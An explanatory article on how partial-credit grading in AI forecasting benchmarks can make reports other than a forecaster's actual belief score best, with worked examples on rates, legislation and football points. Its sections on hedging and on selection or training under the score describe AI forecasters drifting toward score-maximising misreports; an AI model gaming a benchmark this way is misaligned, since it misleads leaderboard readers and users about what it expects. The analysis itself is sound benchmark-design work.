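# Partial Credit in AI Forecasting Benchmarks and Strategic Misreporting

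## What counts as partial credit, and what counts as misreporting?

A forecasting benchmark for AI is a set of questions about events whose outcomes the AI system cannot look up, such as who will win a match, what a price will be on Friday, or whether a bill will pass. Most of the systems are large language models, often with a search tool. Each system submits an answer, and once the organisers know the outcome, they use a grading rule to score the answer against it. The leaderboard ranks systems by their total or average score.

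Exact answers are rare on hard questions. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants forecast the whole football World Cup, and none got more than ten of the 72 group-stage scorelines exactly right. If only exact answers earned points, most of these scoreline forecasts would score zero, including those that missed by a single goal. Many organisers therefore use a partial-credit rule, a grading rule that gives some points to answers that are not exactly right. They usually choose the weights by hand. These weights create a problem because they also affect which answer is worth giving.

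### An example with three outcomes

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate, a 25% chance that it will hold it and a 35% chance that it will raise it. These probabilities are the forecaster's belief. The forecaster's report is what it submits, which can be either one answer or a set of probabilities. In this example, the benchmark requires one answer and gives 10 points if it is right, 5 if it is one step off and none if it is two steps off.

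An answer's expected score is the sum of the points it would earn under each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. For "cut", that is 0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.35 × 0 = 5.25. The credit table below gives the points for every combination of answer and outcome. Its last column gives each answer's expected score if the benchmark awarded 10 points for an exact answer and 0 for any other.

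| Answer | Bank cuts (40%) | Bank holds (25%) | Bank raises (35%) | Expected score | Expected score, exact answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5.25 | 4.00 |
| Hold | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 | 2.50 |
| Raise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.75 | 3.50 |

The report with the highest expected score under the forecaster's belief, which statisticians call the Bayes act, is "hold", even though the forecaster thinks that outcome is the least likely. "Hold" can never be more than one step off, so it earns at least 5 points whatever the bank does. Without the 5 points for being one step off, the best report would be "cut".

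A single answer can earn three kinds of credit. Exact-only credit gives points only when the answer equals the outcome, as with the yes-or-no questions in the daily benchmark of *FutureWorld* (2026), a live environment for training and testing forecasting agents. Near-miss credit gives a fixed share of the points to an answer in a neighbouring or related category, like the 5 points above. Proximity credit falls gradually as a numeric answer moves away from the outcome, and FutureWorld uses it for prices and other quantities. Exact-only credit is not partial credit on its own, but real rules often combine the three kinds. For example, Shianifar and Faiud add a bonus for the exact scoreline to smaller awards for the right result and the right goal difference.

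### Proper rules for probabilities, consistent rules for single answers

Nobody can tell from the table alone whether the forecaster that answered "hold" was being dishonest, because of a difference between the two forms a report can take.

When the report is a set of probabilities, it is the same kind of object as the belief, and one can lay them side by side. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes Q and reports P. A scoring rule is proper if

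S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

so that no report does better in expectation than the belief itself. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Then every departure from the belief costs something. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but a dishonest one can tie with it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 60%, Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. If the grader checks only whether the side they favoured came up, both are right 60% of the time, and Alice's better judgement brings her no advantage. The Brier score, which is strictly proper, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).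 Lower is better, and Alice's expected score is 0.24 while Bob's is 0.40.

Partial credit can break even the weaker property. Suppose the central-bank question asked for probabilities, and the grader added up the credits in the table, weighting each answer's credit by its stated probability. The honest report of 40%, 25% and 35% would have an expected score of 0.40 × 5.25 + 0.25 × 6.25 + 0.35 × 4.75, or about 5.33. A forecaster that put 100% on "hold" would expect 6.25. This is enough to show that the rule is improper, whatever the rest of the benchmark looks like.

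A single answer is different because somebody has to decide how to reduce the forecaster's belief to one answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a point forecast as a summary of the forecaster's probability distribution. Many summaries are possible, such as the most likely outcome, the median (the value with half the probability on either side) or the mean. The benchmark's instruction specifies which one to report. Weather forecasters call such an instruction a directive. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) calls a scoring function consistent with a directive if the forecaster gets its best expected score by following that directive.

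Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, makes this exact. He counts penalties, so lower is better. Write T(F) for the answer that the instruction picks out when the belief is F. The score S is consistent with the instruction if

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every belief F, every t in T(F) and every other answer x, where Y is the outcome and E the expectation under F. The words "every belief" make this demanding. One belief under which following the instruction loses points is enough to refute consistency.

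The central-bank table deducts 5 points for each step between answer and outcome, so the answer with the highest expected score is the one with the lowest expected absolute error, which is the median. With the outcomes in order, the forecaster's cumulative probability passes one half at "hold", so "hold" is both the median and the best-scoring answer. The table is therefore consistent with the instruction "give your median outcome". It is not consistent with "give the most likely outcome", because that answer is "cut", which has an expected score one point lower. It is also not consistent with "give the mean, rounded to the nearest outcome". A forecaster who believes 60% cut and 40% raise has a mean closest to "hold", but the expected score is 5 points for "hold" and 6 for "cut".

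The first two of those cases have the same points and the same belief, and differ only in the wording of the question. Whether a rule for single answers is improper therefore depends on the instruction given with it.

Gneiting shows how much this matters in a simulation where three people forecast a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always reports the true mean. The optimist says 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05. The statistician wins on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist wins on relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician loses on the last two measures, despite knowing the process, because the mean is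 not the forecast that minimizes them. A fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge but also learns the scoring function in advance, beats the other three on both by reporting 0.455 times the mean under absolute error and 2.366 times the mean, about five times as much, under relative error.

### Two meanings of misreporting

A forecaster asked for probabilities misreports when it states probabilities it does not believe. A forecaster asked for a single answer misreports when it gives an answer other than the one requested, such as the middle category when asked for the most likely outcome.

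Forecasters who do either to raise their expected score are hedging. Hedging in this sense can make a forecast much bolder, as when a forecaster reports 100% on "hold" instead of 40%, 25% and 35%. When a rule rewards the same few values on question after question, answers or probability may concentrate on those values, which is called clustering.

Many benchmarks never say which summary of a forecast they want. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on the same problem in surveys of human forecasters, which ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so that some may report means, others medians, and others quantiles. Similarly, the prompt for numeric questions in the daily benchmark of *FutureWorld* tells the agent to make "a clear prediction based on the best data currently available". It doesn't mention a mean, median or mode, or give the scoring formula.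 An agent that shifts its number towards whatever the formula favours therefore breaks no instruction, but readers of the leaderboard don't know what the number represents. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) develops statistical methods for estimating, from a series of past forecasts and outcomes, which summary a forecaster has been reporting. These methods require a track record, and it would be simpler to name the summary in the prompt.

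Gneiting accepts two remedies. Organisers can name the summary they want and use a score consistent with it, or they can publish the score beforehand and let forecasters aim for it. Under the second remedy, the report with the best expected score is by definition what the organisers asked for, so "hold" would be a legitimate answer to the central-bank question. A newspaper that printed it as "AI expects no change" would still be wrong about what the AI expected.

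### Strategic without a strategist

Strategic misreporting can arise without a forecaster that reads the scoring rules and calculates which answer will score best. Suppose two systems have identical beliefs, but one habitually names the most likely outcome and the other names the middle one. On 100 questions like the central-bank question, the first would average 525 points and the second 625. A developer who keeps the higher scorer has selected for the habit of naming the middle outcome, and may well believe that the system knows more.

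Taggart and Loveday, who work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, make the same argument about weather models. They write that when people have "developed, selected, or tuned" systems on a score, the score can improve because the systems have better information or because they have drifted towards the behaviour it rewards. Keeping the scoring formula out of the prompt does not prevent this drift, since the selection happens outside the prompt.

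Training on the score has the same effect, but faster. *FutureWorld* describes training three small open models this way. Each model makes four attempts at every question, stating a probability each time. When the outcome arrives the next day, each attempt receives its negative Brier score as a reward, which is minus the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The training algorithm then shifts the model towards the attempts with higher rewards. This reward pushed the models towards honest probabilities. After eight days, their Brier scores had improved, and their stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely. If the reward came from the central-bank table instead, the same training would push a model towards "hold".

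The credit rule can also have a milder influence on agents that keep notes on what worked and revise their own methods. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) includes comparisons with self-improving agents that received feedback from earlier resolved questions on the same benchmark before the scored round. If such feedback includes the points, the credit rule can shape an agent's habits without changing the model's weights.

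### What it means to say that a model believes something

All of this assumes that an AI system has a belief to depart from. Yang and colleagues treat the probability a model gives for an event as its belief, and they test whether it behaves like one. Its calibration, meaning the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, stayed stable when they varied the prompt and when they estimated the probability by other methods. Most of the models also handled the logic of mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly. This approach requires no view about what goes on inside the model, but it does require stability, because a model that gives 40% under one phrasing and 70% under another has no fixed belief to misreport.

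A single confidence figure does not fully describe an assistant's beliefs. In AI World Cup 2026, each assistant gave a confidence figure for every scoreline it picked, and the averages ranged from about 61% to 73%. The scorelines were exactly right between 7% and 14% of the time, and the results (win, draw or loss) were right between 58% and 64% of the time. The assistants may have been wildly overconfident about scorelines, or they may have been giving their confidence in the result. Shianifar and Faiud warn against reading the confidence figures as calibrated probabilities. Even a calibrated probability for one scoreline would not give the probabilities of each of the others, which are needed to work out the best report.

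If a model has been trained under a rule that rewards the middle answer, its stated probabilities may have moved to the middle as well. Its answers would then agree with those probabilities, so comparing the two would not reveal the distortion. It would show up only as poor calibration when the probabilities are checked against outcomes.

### Which benchmarks grade answers and which grade probabilities

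AI World Cup 2026, the FutureWorld daily benchmark and FutureX, a live benchmark with weekly question sets, award points for single answers. Open-ended questions make up 70% of FutureX's overall score, according to the weights in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*. FutureX was still running in September 2026, when *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) took results from three of its rounds. That paper left the open-ended levels out of its main comparison as unsuited to a study of probability forecasts. Other benchmarks, including ForecastBench, Prophet Arena, FABench and Bench to the Future 3, collect probabilities and grade them with the Brier score or a related score. ForecastBench's official metric has been an adjusted Brier index since March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*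 (2026). Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena. FABench, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), has 287 questions, and Bench to the Future 3, from the company FutureSearch, has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numeric ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses logarithmic scores in its FutureEval benchmark and has bots submit a whole probability distribution for numeric questions. Among the football benchmarks, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) requests calibrated probabilities in its tournament prompt. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 systems, collects probabilities for win, draw and loss, which it grades with the Brier score, and also a single scoreline, which earns partial credit when it comes close.

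## When does partial credit pay for an answer the forecaster does not believe?

In the central-bank example, awarding 5 points for an answer one step off made the least likely outcome the best report. With three or more outcomes, any table that gives more points for some wrong answers than for others will, under some beliefs, make the expected score higher for naming an outcome other than the most likely one.

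### The credit table

Write C(a, y) for the credit table's entry for answer a and outcome y, and p(y) for the probability that the forecaster gives to y. The expected score of answer a, or its expected credit, is

V(a) = Σ p(y) C(a, y),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster gives three ordered outcomes probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, and the benchmark awards 1 point for an exact answer and 0.5 for an adjacent one. Reporting the middle outcome gives an expected credit of 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.55. Reporting either end gives 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.50, so the forecaster maximizes expected credit by reporting the outcome it considers least likely.

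Over 100 such questions, a forecaster that always names the middle would average 55 points with 10 exact answers, while one that always names an end would average 50 points with 45 exact answers. The leaderboard would usually rank the first forecaster higher.

An organiser could fix this case by lowering the near-miss credit. If an adjacent answer earns c points, the forecaster expects 0.10 + 0.90c points from the middle answer and 0.45 + 0.10c from either end, so the middle scores higher on average only when c is above 0.4375. But a lower credit can still reward misreporting when the forecaster's beliefs are closer to even. At c = 0.1, a forecaster who assigns the three answers probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% expects 0.388 points from the middle and 0.372 from either end.

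### Which tables reward the most likely outcome

With three or more outcomes, the table must meet two conditions for the most likely outcome to be a best report whatever the forecaster believes. Under any given outcome, all wrong answers must earn the same number of points. The bonus for an exact answer (its points minus those of a wrong answer) must also be the same for every outcome.

The proof uses beliefs in which two outcomes, i and j, are tied for most likely. Both must then be best reports, so they have the same expected credit. (This holds even if the scoring rule only has to reward the most likely answer when there is no tie. If i is slightly more likely, answer i must earn at least as much expected credit as j, and the reverse must hold if j is slightly more likely. The two expected credits therefore become equal as the difference in probability shrinks to zero.) The extra credit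 that i earns over j under outcome y is D(y) = C(i, y) − C(j, y), so equal expected credit means that Σ p(y) D(y) = 0.

1. Give i and j 50% each. Then D(i) + D(j) = 0.
2. Give i and j 40% each, and the other 20% to some outcome k. Then 0.4 × [D(i) + D(j)] + 0.2 × D(k) = 0. The bracket is zero by step 1, so D(k) = 0. In other words, answers i and j, which are both wrong when k happens, earn the same points.
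3. Since i, j and k could be any three outcomes, all wrong answers earn the same under any outcome y. Call this amount w(y).
4. Step 1 now becomes C(i, i) − w(i) = C(j, j) − w(j), so the bonus for an exact answer is some constant B.

If a table passes both conditions and B is positive, the outcome the forecaster considers most likely always has the highest expected credit. This is because the expected credit of answer a is Σ p(y) w(y) + B × p(a), and only the last term depends on the answer.

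Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves the result differently. He works with losses instead of credits, and assumes that a right answer never has a larger loss than a wrong one. Adding a constant to a column, or multiplying the whole table by a positive number, doesn't change which answer is best. Apart from such changes, the only table that always favours the most likely outcome assigns a loss of 1 to every error and 0 to a right answer.

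Organisers who want forecasters to report the answer they believe can still give every wrong answer a consolation point, or give everyone extra points when the outcome was a shock, but they can't give more points to wrong answers that came closer.

With two outcomes, each has only one wrong answer, so the only remaining condition is that the bonus for a correct answer is the same under both. A yes-or-no benchmark can break that condition without any partial credit. Suppose it gives 2 points for correctly predicting a rare event, 1 for correctly predicting that it won't happen, and 0 for a wrong answer. A forecaster who puts the event at 40% believes "no" is more likely, but expects 0.8 points from "yes" and 0.6 from "no".

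### A table that rewards bolder answers

Near-miss credit tends to pull answers towards the middle of a scale, because categories at the ends have fewer neighbours. An uneven bonus can pull them the other way. Taggart and Loveday analyse a table that Potts and colleagues published in 1996 for three ordered categories that are equally common in the long run. In ninths of a point, it reads:

| Answer | Outcome low | Outcome middle | Outcome high |
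|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | −1 | −7 |
| Middle | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| High | −7 | −1 | 8 |

Each row adds up to zero, so a forecaster who names the same category every time averages zero points. Meteorologists call such a table equitable. The table that gives 1 point for exact answers and 0.5 for adjacent ones isn't equitable, because a forecaster would average 0.67 points by always naming the middle category and 0.50 by always naming an end category.

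However, making a score equitable can give forecasters a reason to report a category they don't think is the most likely. Here a correct "middle" earns 2 ninths and a correct "high" earns 8. Taggart and Loveday consider a forecaster who gives "low", "middle" and "high" probabilities of 5%, 65% and 30%. The expected score is 0.95 ninths for "middle" and 1.40 for "high", so the forecaster does best by reporting "high", even though it is less than half as likely as "middle". If the forecaster gives "low" no probability, "high" becomes the best report once its probability passes 25%, when "middle" is still almost three times as likely.

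### How the weights select a summary

Some credit tables match a familiar summary of the forecaster's belief. With three ordered outcomes, 1 point for an exact answer and none for being two steps off, the summary depends on the credit for being one step off:

| Credit for one step off | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | The most likely outcome |
| 0.5 | The median |
| 0.75 | The mean, rounded to the nearest outcome |
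| 1 | The middle outcome, whatever the belief |

If an answer one step off earns half a point, credit falls linearly with the size of the miss. If it earns three-quarters of a point, the loss grows with the square of the miss, so a two-step miss loses four times as much as a one-step miss. If it earns a full point, no answer can beat the middle one, which always earns full credit.

An organiser may raise the near-miss credit from 0.5 to 0.75 only to be more generous, but the change can also make the best-scoring answer differ from the outcome a forecaster thinks most likely. For example, a forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of a cut and a 40% chance of a raise would now maximise their expected score by answering "hold", which scores 0.75 in either case, instead of "cut", which scores 0.6 on average.

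When partial credit is half a point, an outcome at one end of the scale is the best report only if its probability is at least half. If it is the most likely outcome but has a probability below half, reporting the middle outcome has a higher expected score. If all possible beliefs over three outcomes are weighted equally, the middle outcome is the median, and therefore the best report, for half of them, but it is the most likely outcome for only a third. The instruction "name the most likely outcome" therefore conflicts with the scoring table for one belief in six.

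Possible answers can be further apart on a longer scale. Suppose a forecaster has to say how many of eight bills a legislature will pass before its recess. It gives a 30% chance to none, 10% to one, 20% to two and 10% to three. Because the parties may strike a deal, it also gives 20% to seven and 10% to all eight. The table below shows the expected credit under four rules that each give 1 point for an exact answer, with the highest value in each column in bold. The linear rule subtracts an eighth of a point for each bill by which the answer is off. The squared rule subtracts the squared error divided by 64.

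| Answer | Exact-only | Full credit within one bill | Linear decline | Squared decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.30** | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.700** | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.675 | **0.86** |

Answers from 4 to 8 never come first. So a forecaster with one fixed belief has four different best reports, depending on the rule.

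Exact-only credit pays p(a), so the best report is the mode, which is the statistical name for the most likely outcome.

When a benchmark gives full credit for answers within a set tolerance of the outcome and none outside it, the expected score is the probability that the outcome lands in a window around the answer. The best report is therefore the centre of the window that holds the most probability, called the modal interval. Here that window runs from 0 to 2 and holds 60%, so the best report is 1.

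When credit declines linearly, raising the answer from 1 to 2 gains an eighth of a point if two or more bills pass and loses an eighth otherwise. The chance of two or more is 60%, so the change raises the expected score. Going from 2 to 3 lowers it, because the chance of three or more is only 40%. The expected score is highest at the median, here 2, where the probabilities of a higher and a lower outcome are equal.

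When credit falls with the square of the miss, expected credit depends on the expected squared miss, which equals the variance of the forecaster's belief plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean of that belief. In this example, the expected squared miss is 9 + (a − 3)², where a is the answer, and it is smallest when the answer is the mean, 3.

Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* gives the general version of these matches, including for rules that penalize overshooting and undershooting differently. If overshooting loses three times as much credit per unit as undershooting, the best report is the value with a 25% chance of the outcome falling below it. The matches for the mean and median also require credit to keep declining across the whole scale. If credit stays at zero beyond some distance, outcomes further away no longer affect the choice, and the rule starts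 to resemble a tolerance.

Many scoring rules are consistent with the mean or the median, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that full credit within a fixed tolerance and none outside it is essentially the only rule consistent with the modal interval. An organiser who wants the modal interval therefore can't add a little credit for answers just outside the tolerance.

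### Instructions that no rule can match

Some instructions, such as "name the second most likely outcome", have no consistent rule. Suppose one forecaster assigns three outcomes probabilities of 40%, 60% and 0%, and another assigns them 40%, 0% and 60%. The first outcome is second most likely for both, so a consistent rule would have to make it a best answer under both beliefs. Expected credit is a weighted sum of probabilities, so an answer that is best under two beliefs is also best under their average. The first outcome would then be a best answer under the average belief of 40%, 30% and 30%, even though it is the most likely outcome there.

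For questions with a finite list of answers, *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives a complete test. An instruction divides the space of possible beliefs into regions, one for each answer, and a suitable credit table exists only if these regions form a power diagram. Each region in a power diagram has a centre and a weight, and a belief belongs to the region for which the squared distance to the centre, minus the weight, is smallest, so the boundaries between regions are always straight.

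Asking for the most likely value also fails when the outcome is continuous, such as a price or a temperature. Exact-only credit gives forecasters no reason to report that value, because every answer has zero chance of being exactly right. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, show that no other scoring rule always makes the most likely value the single best answer, even if every belief is a smooth curve with one peak.

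The argument starts with two beliefs that are almost flat over the same range of prices, one with a slight peak at 20 and the other with a slight peak at 30. A consistent rule would have to favour the answer 20 under the first belief and 30 under the second. But as the two beliefs flatten, they approach the same flat belief, so 20 and 30 must have the same expected credit when every price in the range is equally likely. Repeating this for different ranges and pairs of answers shows that any such rule would have to give all answers essentially the same credit, so it couldn't favour the peak.

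A small tolerance is the closest substitute. If the belief has a single peak, the centre of the modal interval moves towards that peak as the tolerance shrinks. But hardly any answer then earns points, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

### From a model's samples to its best report

A language model that gives one answer often reports something close to the mode, its most probable answer, by default. Under greedy decoding, it picks the most probable next piece of text at each step. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) notes that this approximates the mode, which is the best answer to report under exact-match grading, whereas the mean is best under squared error and the median under absolute error. In many examples from a set of Amazon reviews, the mean of the model's distribution was closer to the human rating than the mode was. *TRACT* (2025) applies the same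 reasoning to language models that grade text.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) extends this to sets, graphs and other kinds of answer. Its method samples several responses from a model, converts each into a form that a computer can compare, and finds the answer with the lowest expected loss under the chosen metric. The model need not have produced that answer itself. In tests on question answering, summarisation and translation, these answers consistently beat those from beam search, a standard method that looks for a high-probability text.

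Tomov and colleagues didn't test forecasting, but a developer could put the same step between a forecasting model and a benchmark. If ten samples on the question about bills were 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7 and 8, a short program could submit 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on the credit rule. The program would add no information about the legislature, but it would raise the model's expected score whenever the default answer wasn't already the best one under the rule.

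### When the conflict disappears

The theorem requires only one belief for which some other report earns more expected credit than the most likely outcome, so it doesn't show that the problem is common. If a belief has a single peak and is symmetric around it, its mode, median and mean coincide, and the modal interval is centred on the same point. For such a belief, the peak is a best report whenever the credit depends only on the size of the miss and never rises as the miss grows. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by the economist Clive Granger that covers this case.

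For example, a forecaster who gives five ordered outcomes 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% should name the third outcome under every rule in the table for the bills. If exact answers earn 1 point and adjacent ones earn 0.5, the forecaster's expected score is 0.60 points for naming the third outcome and 0.45 for naming either neighbour.

If the distribution has a single peak but isn't symmetric, the most likely outcome may not have the highest expected credit. Suppose the probabilities are 5%, 35%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The second outcome is the most likely, but its expected credit is 0.525, compared with 0.575 for the third, because more of the remaining probability lies above the peak than below it.

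This kind of imbalance occurs whenever the most likely outcome is at the end of the scale. If four ordered outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, choosing the first earns an expected credit of 0.55, while choosing the second earns 0.60. Counts of rare events often follow this pattern, since zero may be the most likely value and a count can't be negative.

Honest reporting is also the best strategy for a forecaster who gives one outcome more than half the probability, provided that adjacent answers earn at most half the points of an exact one and all other wrong answers earn nothing. This is not guaranteed when adjacent answers earn more. For example, if an exact answer earns 1 point and an adjacent one earns 0.75, a forecaster who assigns probabilities of 60%, 0% and 40% to three consecutive outcomes expects 0.60 points from reporting the first and 0.75 from reporting the middle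 one, which it considers impossible.

So the conflict arises mostly when a forecaster's beliefs are uncertain or lopsided. Forecasters tend to have such beliefs on the kind of question for which organisers adopt partial credit. In AI World Cup 2026, for instance, the low share of scorelines predicted exactly suggests that any one scoreline rarely has more than half the probability.

### When a near miss is worth something

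Defenders of partial credit can reply that the most likely outcome is often the wrong thing to ask for. Gneiting quotes the statistician David Hand's view that counting all errors equally "is rarely what users of classification methods really want". In another paper, Gneiting cites Henderson, Jones and Stare, who studied predictions of how long patients will live. They argue that most people would consider a prediction of two months reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months, so they propose full credit for any prediction within a factor of two. Under that rule, the best report is the centre of the most probable window on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equal distances.

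This reply is right when the credit table reflects the loss a miss causes someone. For example, a company treasurer budgeting for next year's interest payments might lose money in proportion to the error. Under the belief in the central-bank example, budgeting for "hold" minimises the treasurer's expected loss, even though "cut" is the most likely outcome. In such a case the organiser should keep the table and change the instruction to match it.

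But the table doesn't suit every user. A trader whose bet pays only if the named outcome happens would want "cut", and would do worst by following a leaderboard that rewards "hold". One set of weights can't serve both the treasurer and the trader, and weights that an organiser picked because half a point seemed fair may serve neither. Gneiting's 2017 paper concludes that, because the most probable value often fails to minimise expected loss, there may be reason to work with probabilities instead of single answers. The treasurer and the trader could then each use the probabilities and their own costs to work out the best answer.

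## Which scorelines do football points reward?

The points in AI football contests come from the prediction games that people play with friends and colleagues, and do not represent anyone's losses. AI World Cup 2026 began as a public points competition, according to Shianifar and Faiud, and *LLM-SoccerArena* credits its points to Kicktipp, a German website that hosts such games. The University of Cologne's World Cup contest for AI models is the same project as LLM-SoccerArena. The university's *Artificial intelligence football championship* calls it by that name, lists the same points, and credits three professors who are among the *LLM-SoccerArena* paper's authors.

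A third benchmark, WorldCupArena (13 systems), scores exact answers and close misses separately. At least two more benchmarks covered the same tournament. For *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) questioned six models before every kickoff. For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected probabilities for win, draw and loss.

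### How the points add up

AI World Cup 2026 gives 5 points for the exact score, 3 for the right outcome (home win, draw or away win), 2 for the right winner if the match isn't drawn, and 1 for the right goal difference. A forecast receives the total of all the awards it qualifies for. LLM-SoccerArena gives 5 points for the exact score, 2 for the right goal difference and 1 for the right outcome, but a forecast receives only the highest of these.

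| Forecast | AI World Cup 2026 | LLM-SoccerArena |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, one side wins | 11 | 5 |
| Right winner and margin, wrong score | 6 | 2 |
| Right winner, wrong margin | 5 | 1 |
| Exact score, draw | 9 | 5 |
| Draw, wrong score | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong outcome | 0 | 0 |

Under AI World Cup 2026's scoring, a forecaster who gets only the winner right earns more points than one who forecasts 1–1 in a match that ends 2–2.

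### An even match

Suppose a forecaster expects each side to score 1.3 goals on average. A common model treats the two sides' goals as independent Poisson variables, so a side that averages m goals scores exactly k with probability e^(−m) m^k / k!. With m = 1.3, a side has a 27.3% chance of no goals, 35.4% of one, 23.0% of two and 10.0% of three. Multiplying the two sides' probabilities gives the chance of each scoreline, and adding the chances of the relevant scorelines gives the chance of a win, draw or loss. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) does this with a grid of 0 to 14 goals for each team.

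In this match, each side has a 0.368 probability of winning, and a draw has a probability of 0.264. The most likely scoreline is 1–1, with a probability of 0.354 × 0.354, or 12.6%. The last three columns below show the expected points for four answers. In the final column, a correctly predicted draw with the wrong score earns 1 point instead of 2.

| Answer | Chance of being exact | AI World Cup 2026 | LLM-SoccerArena | LLM-SoccerArena, no goal-difference credit for draws |
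|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 12.6% | 1.68 | **0.90** | 0.77 |
| 1–0 | 9.7% | **2.53** | 0.86 | **0.86** |
| 2–1 | 8.2% | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0–0 | 7.4% | 1.43 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

In AI World Cup 2026, a forecaster that predicts 1–0 can expect 2.53 points: 5 × 0.097 for the exact score, plus (3 + 2) × 0.368 for the outcome and the winner, plus 1 × 0.205 for a one-goal margin. Predicting 1–1 has an expected value of 1.69 points, from 5 × 0.126 for the exact score plus (3 + 1) × 0.264 for the outcome and the margin. A forecaster that thinks 1–1 is the most likely scoreline, and predicts it, therefore gives up a third of the points it could expect from predicting 1–0.

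Most of this gap comes from the 2 points for the winner, which no draw can earn. Without them, 1–0 would still be ahead, but only by 1.79 to 1.68, because a win for either side is more likely than a draw.

A match with fewer goals isolates the effect of the winner's points. If each side averages 0.8 goals, 0–0 is the likeliest scoreline (20.2%, against 16.2% for 1–0) and a draw is the likeliest outcome (35.3%, against 32.3% for each side's win). A forecaster asked for either the likeliest score or the likeliest outcome would forecast a draw, but AI World Cup 2026 gives an expected 2.64 points for 1–0 and 2.42 for 0–0. If the organisers dropped the winner's points, the expected score for 1–0 would fall to 2.00 and 0–0 would be the best report. Under the current rules, 0–0 beats 1–0 only when evenly matched sides average less than about 0.74 goals each.

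A model with independent Poisson goals approximates real football results but produces too few draws, as Heuer (2020) notes in *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast*. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) describes a method by Dixon and Coles that statisticians often use to correct the probabilities of low scores, where the independence assumption is least accurate. Such a correction would not make 1–1 the best forecast under AI World Cup 2026. In the even match, 1–1 would need almost 6 extra percentage points of probability, taken equally from 1–0 and 0–1, to match the best forecast's expected points.

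The tournament results show the same pattern. *How the five AIs actually did*, a personal blog post (Glenister, 2026), lists five models' forecasts for all 72 group matches next to the final scores. GPT-5.5 forecast 1–1 in 21 of them. Six of those matches were drawn, one of them 1–1, so these forecasts would have earned 29 points under AI World Cup 2026's rule. Forecasting 1–0 to the first-named team in all 21 would have earned 50 points, and 1–0 to the second-named team 66. Choosing the 1–0 winner by coin toss would have averaged 58 points, twice as many as the draws. Twenty-one matches are a small sample, but the Poisson example predicts similar totals of about 35 points for the draws and 53 for the one-goal wins.

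### Does a drawn match have a goal difference?

Under LLM-SoccerArena's points, the best report for the even match depends on how a 1–1 forecast scores when the match ends 0–0 or 2–2. If it earns 2 points for a correct goal difference of zero, 1–1 is the best report. If it earns only 1 point for a correct outcome, 1–0 is better.

The paper's wording supports the first reading, because it defines the goal-difference measure as the "correct signed goal difference", and a 1–1 forecast for a 2–2 match meets that definition. But Kicktipp, the site that inspired the points, gives no goal-difference points for draws. Under the standard rule in its *Valuable tips for the point rules settings*, a correct winner earns 2 points, a correct margin 3 and an exact score 4, while a correctly forecast draw earns 4 if the score is exact and 2 otherwise. Other contests state the more generous rule. In Profnet's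 *Tipp WM Rules*, for example, a 2–2 forecast for a match that ends 1–1 earns the points for goal difference. LLM-SoccerArena's code is public, so anyone can check whether it follows the paper's definition.

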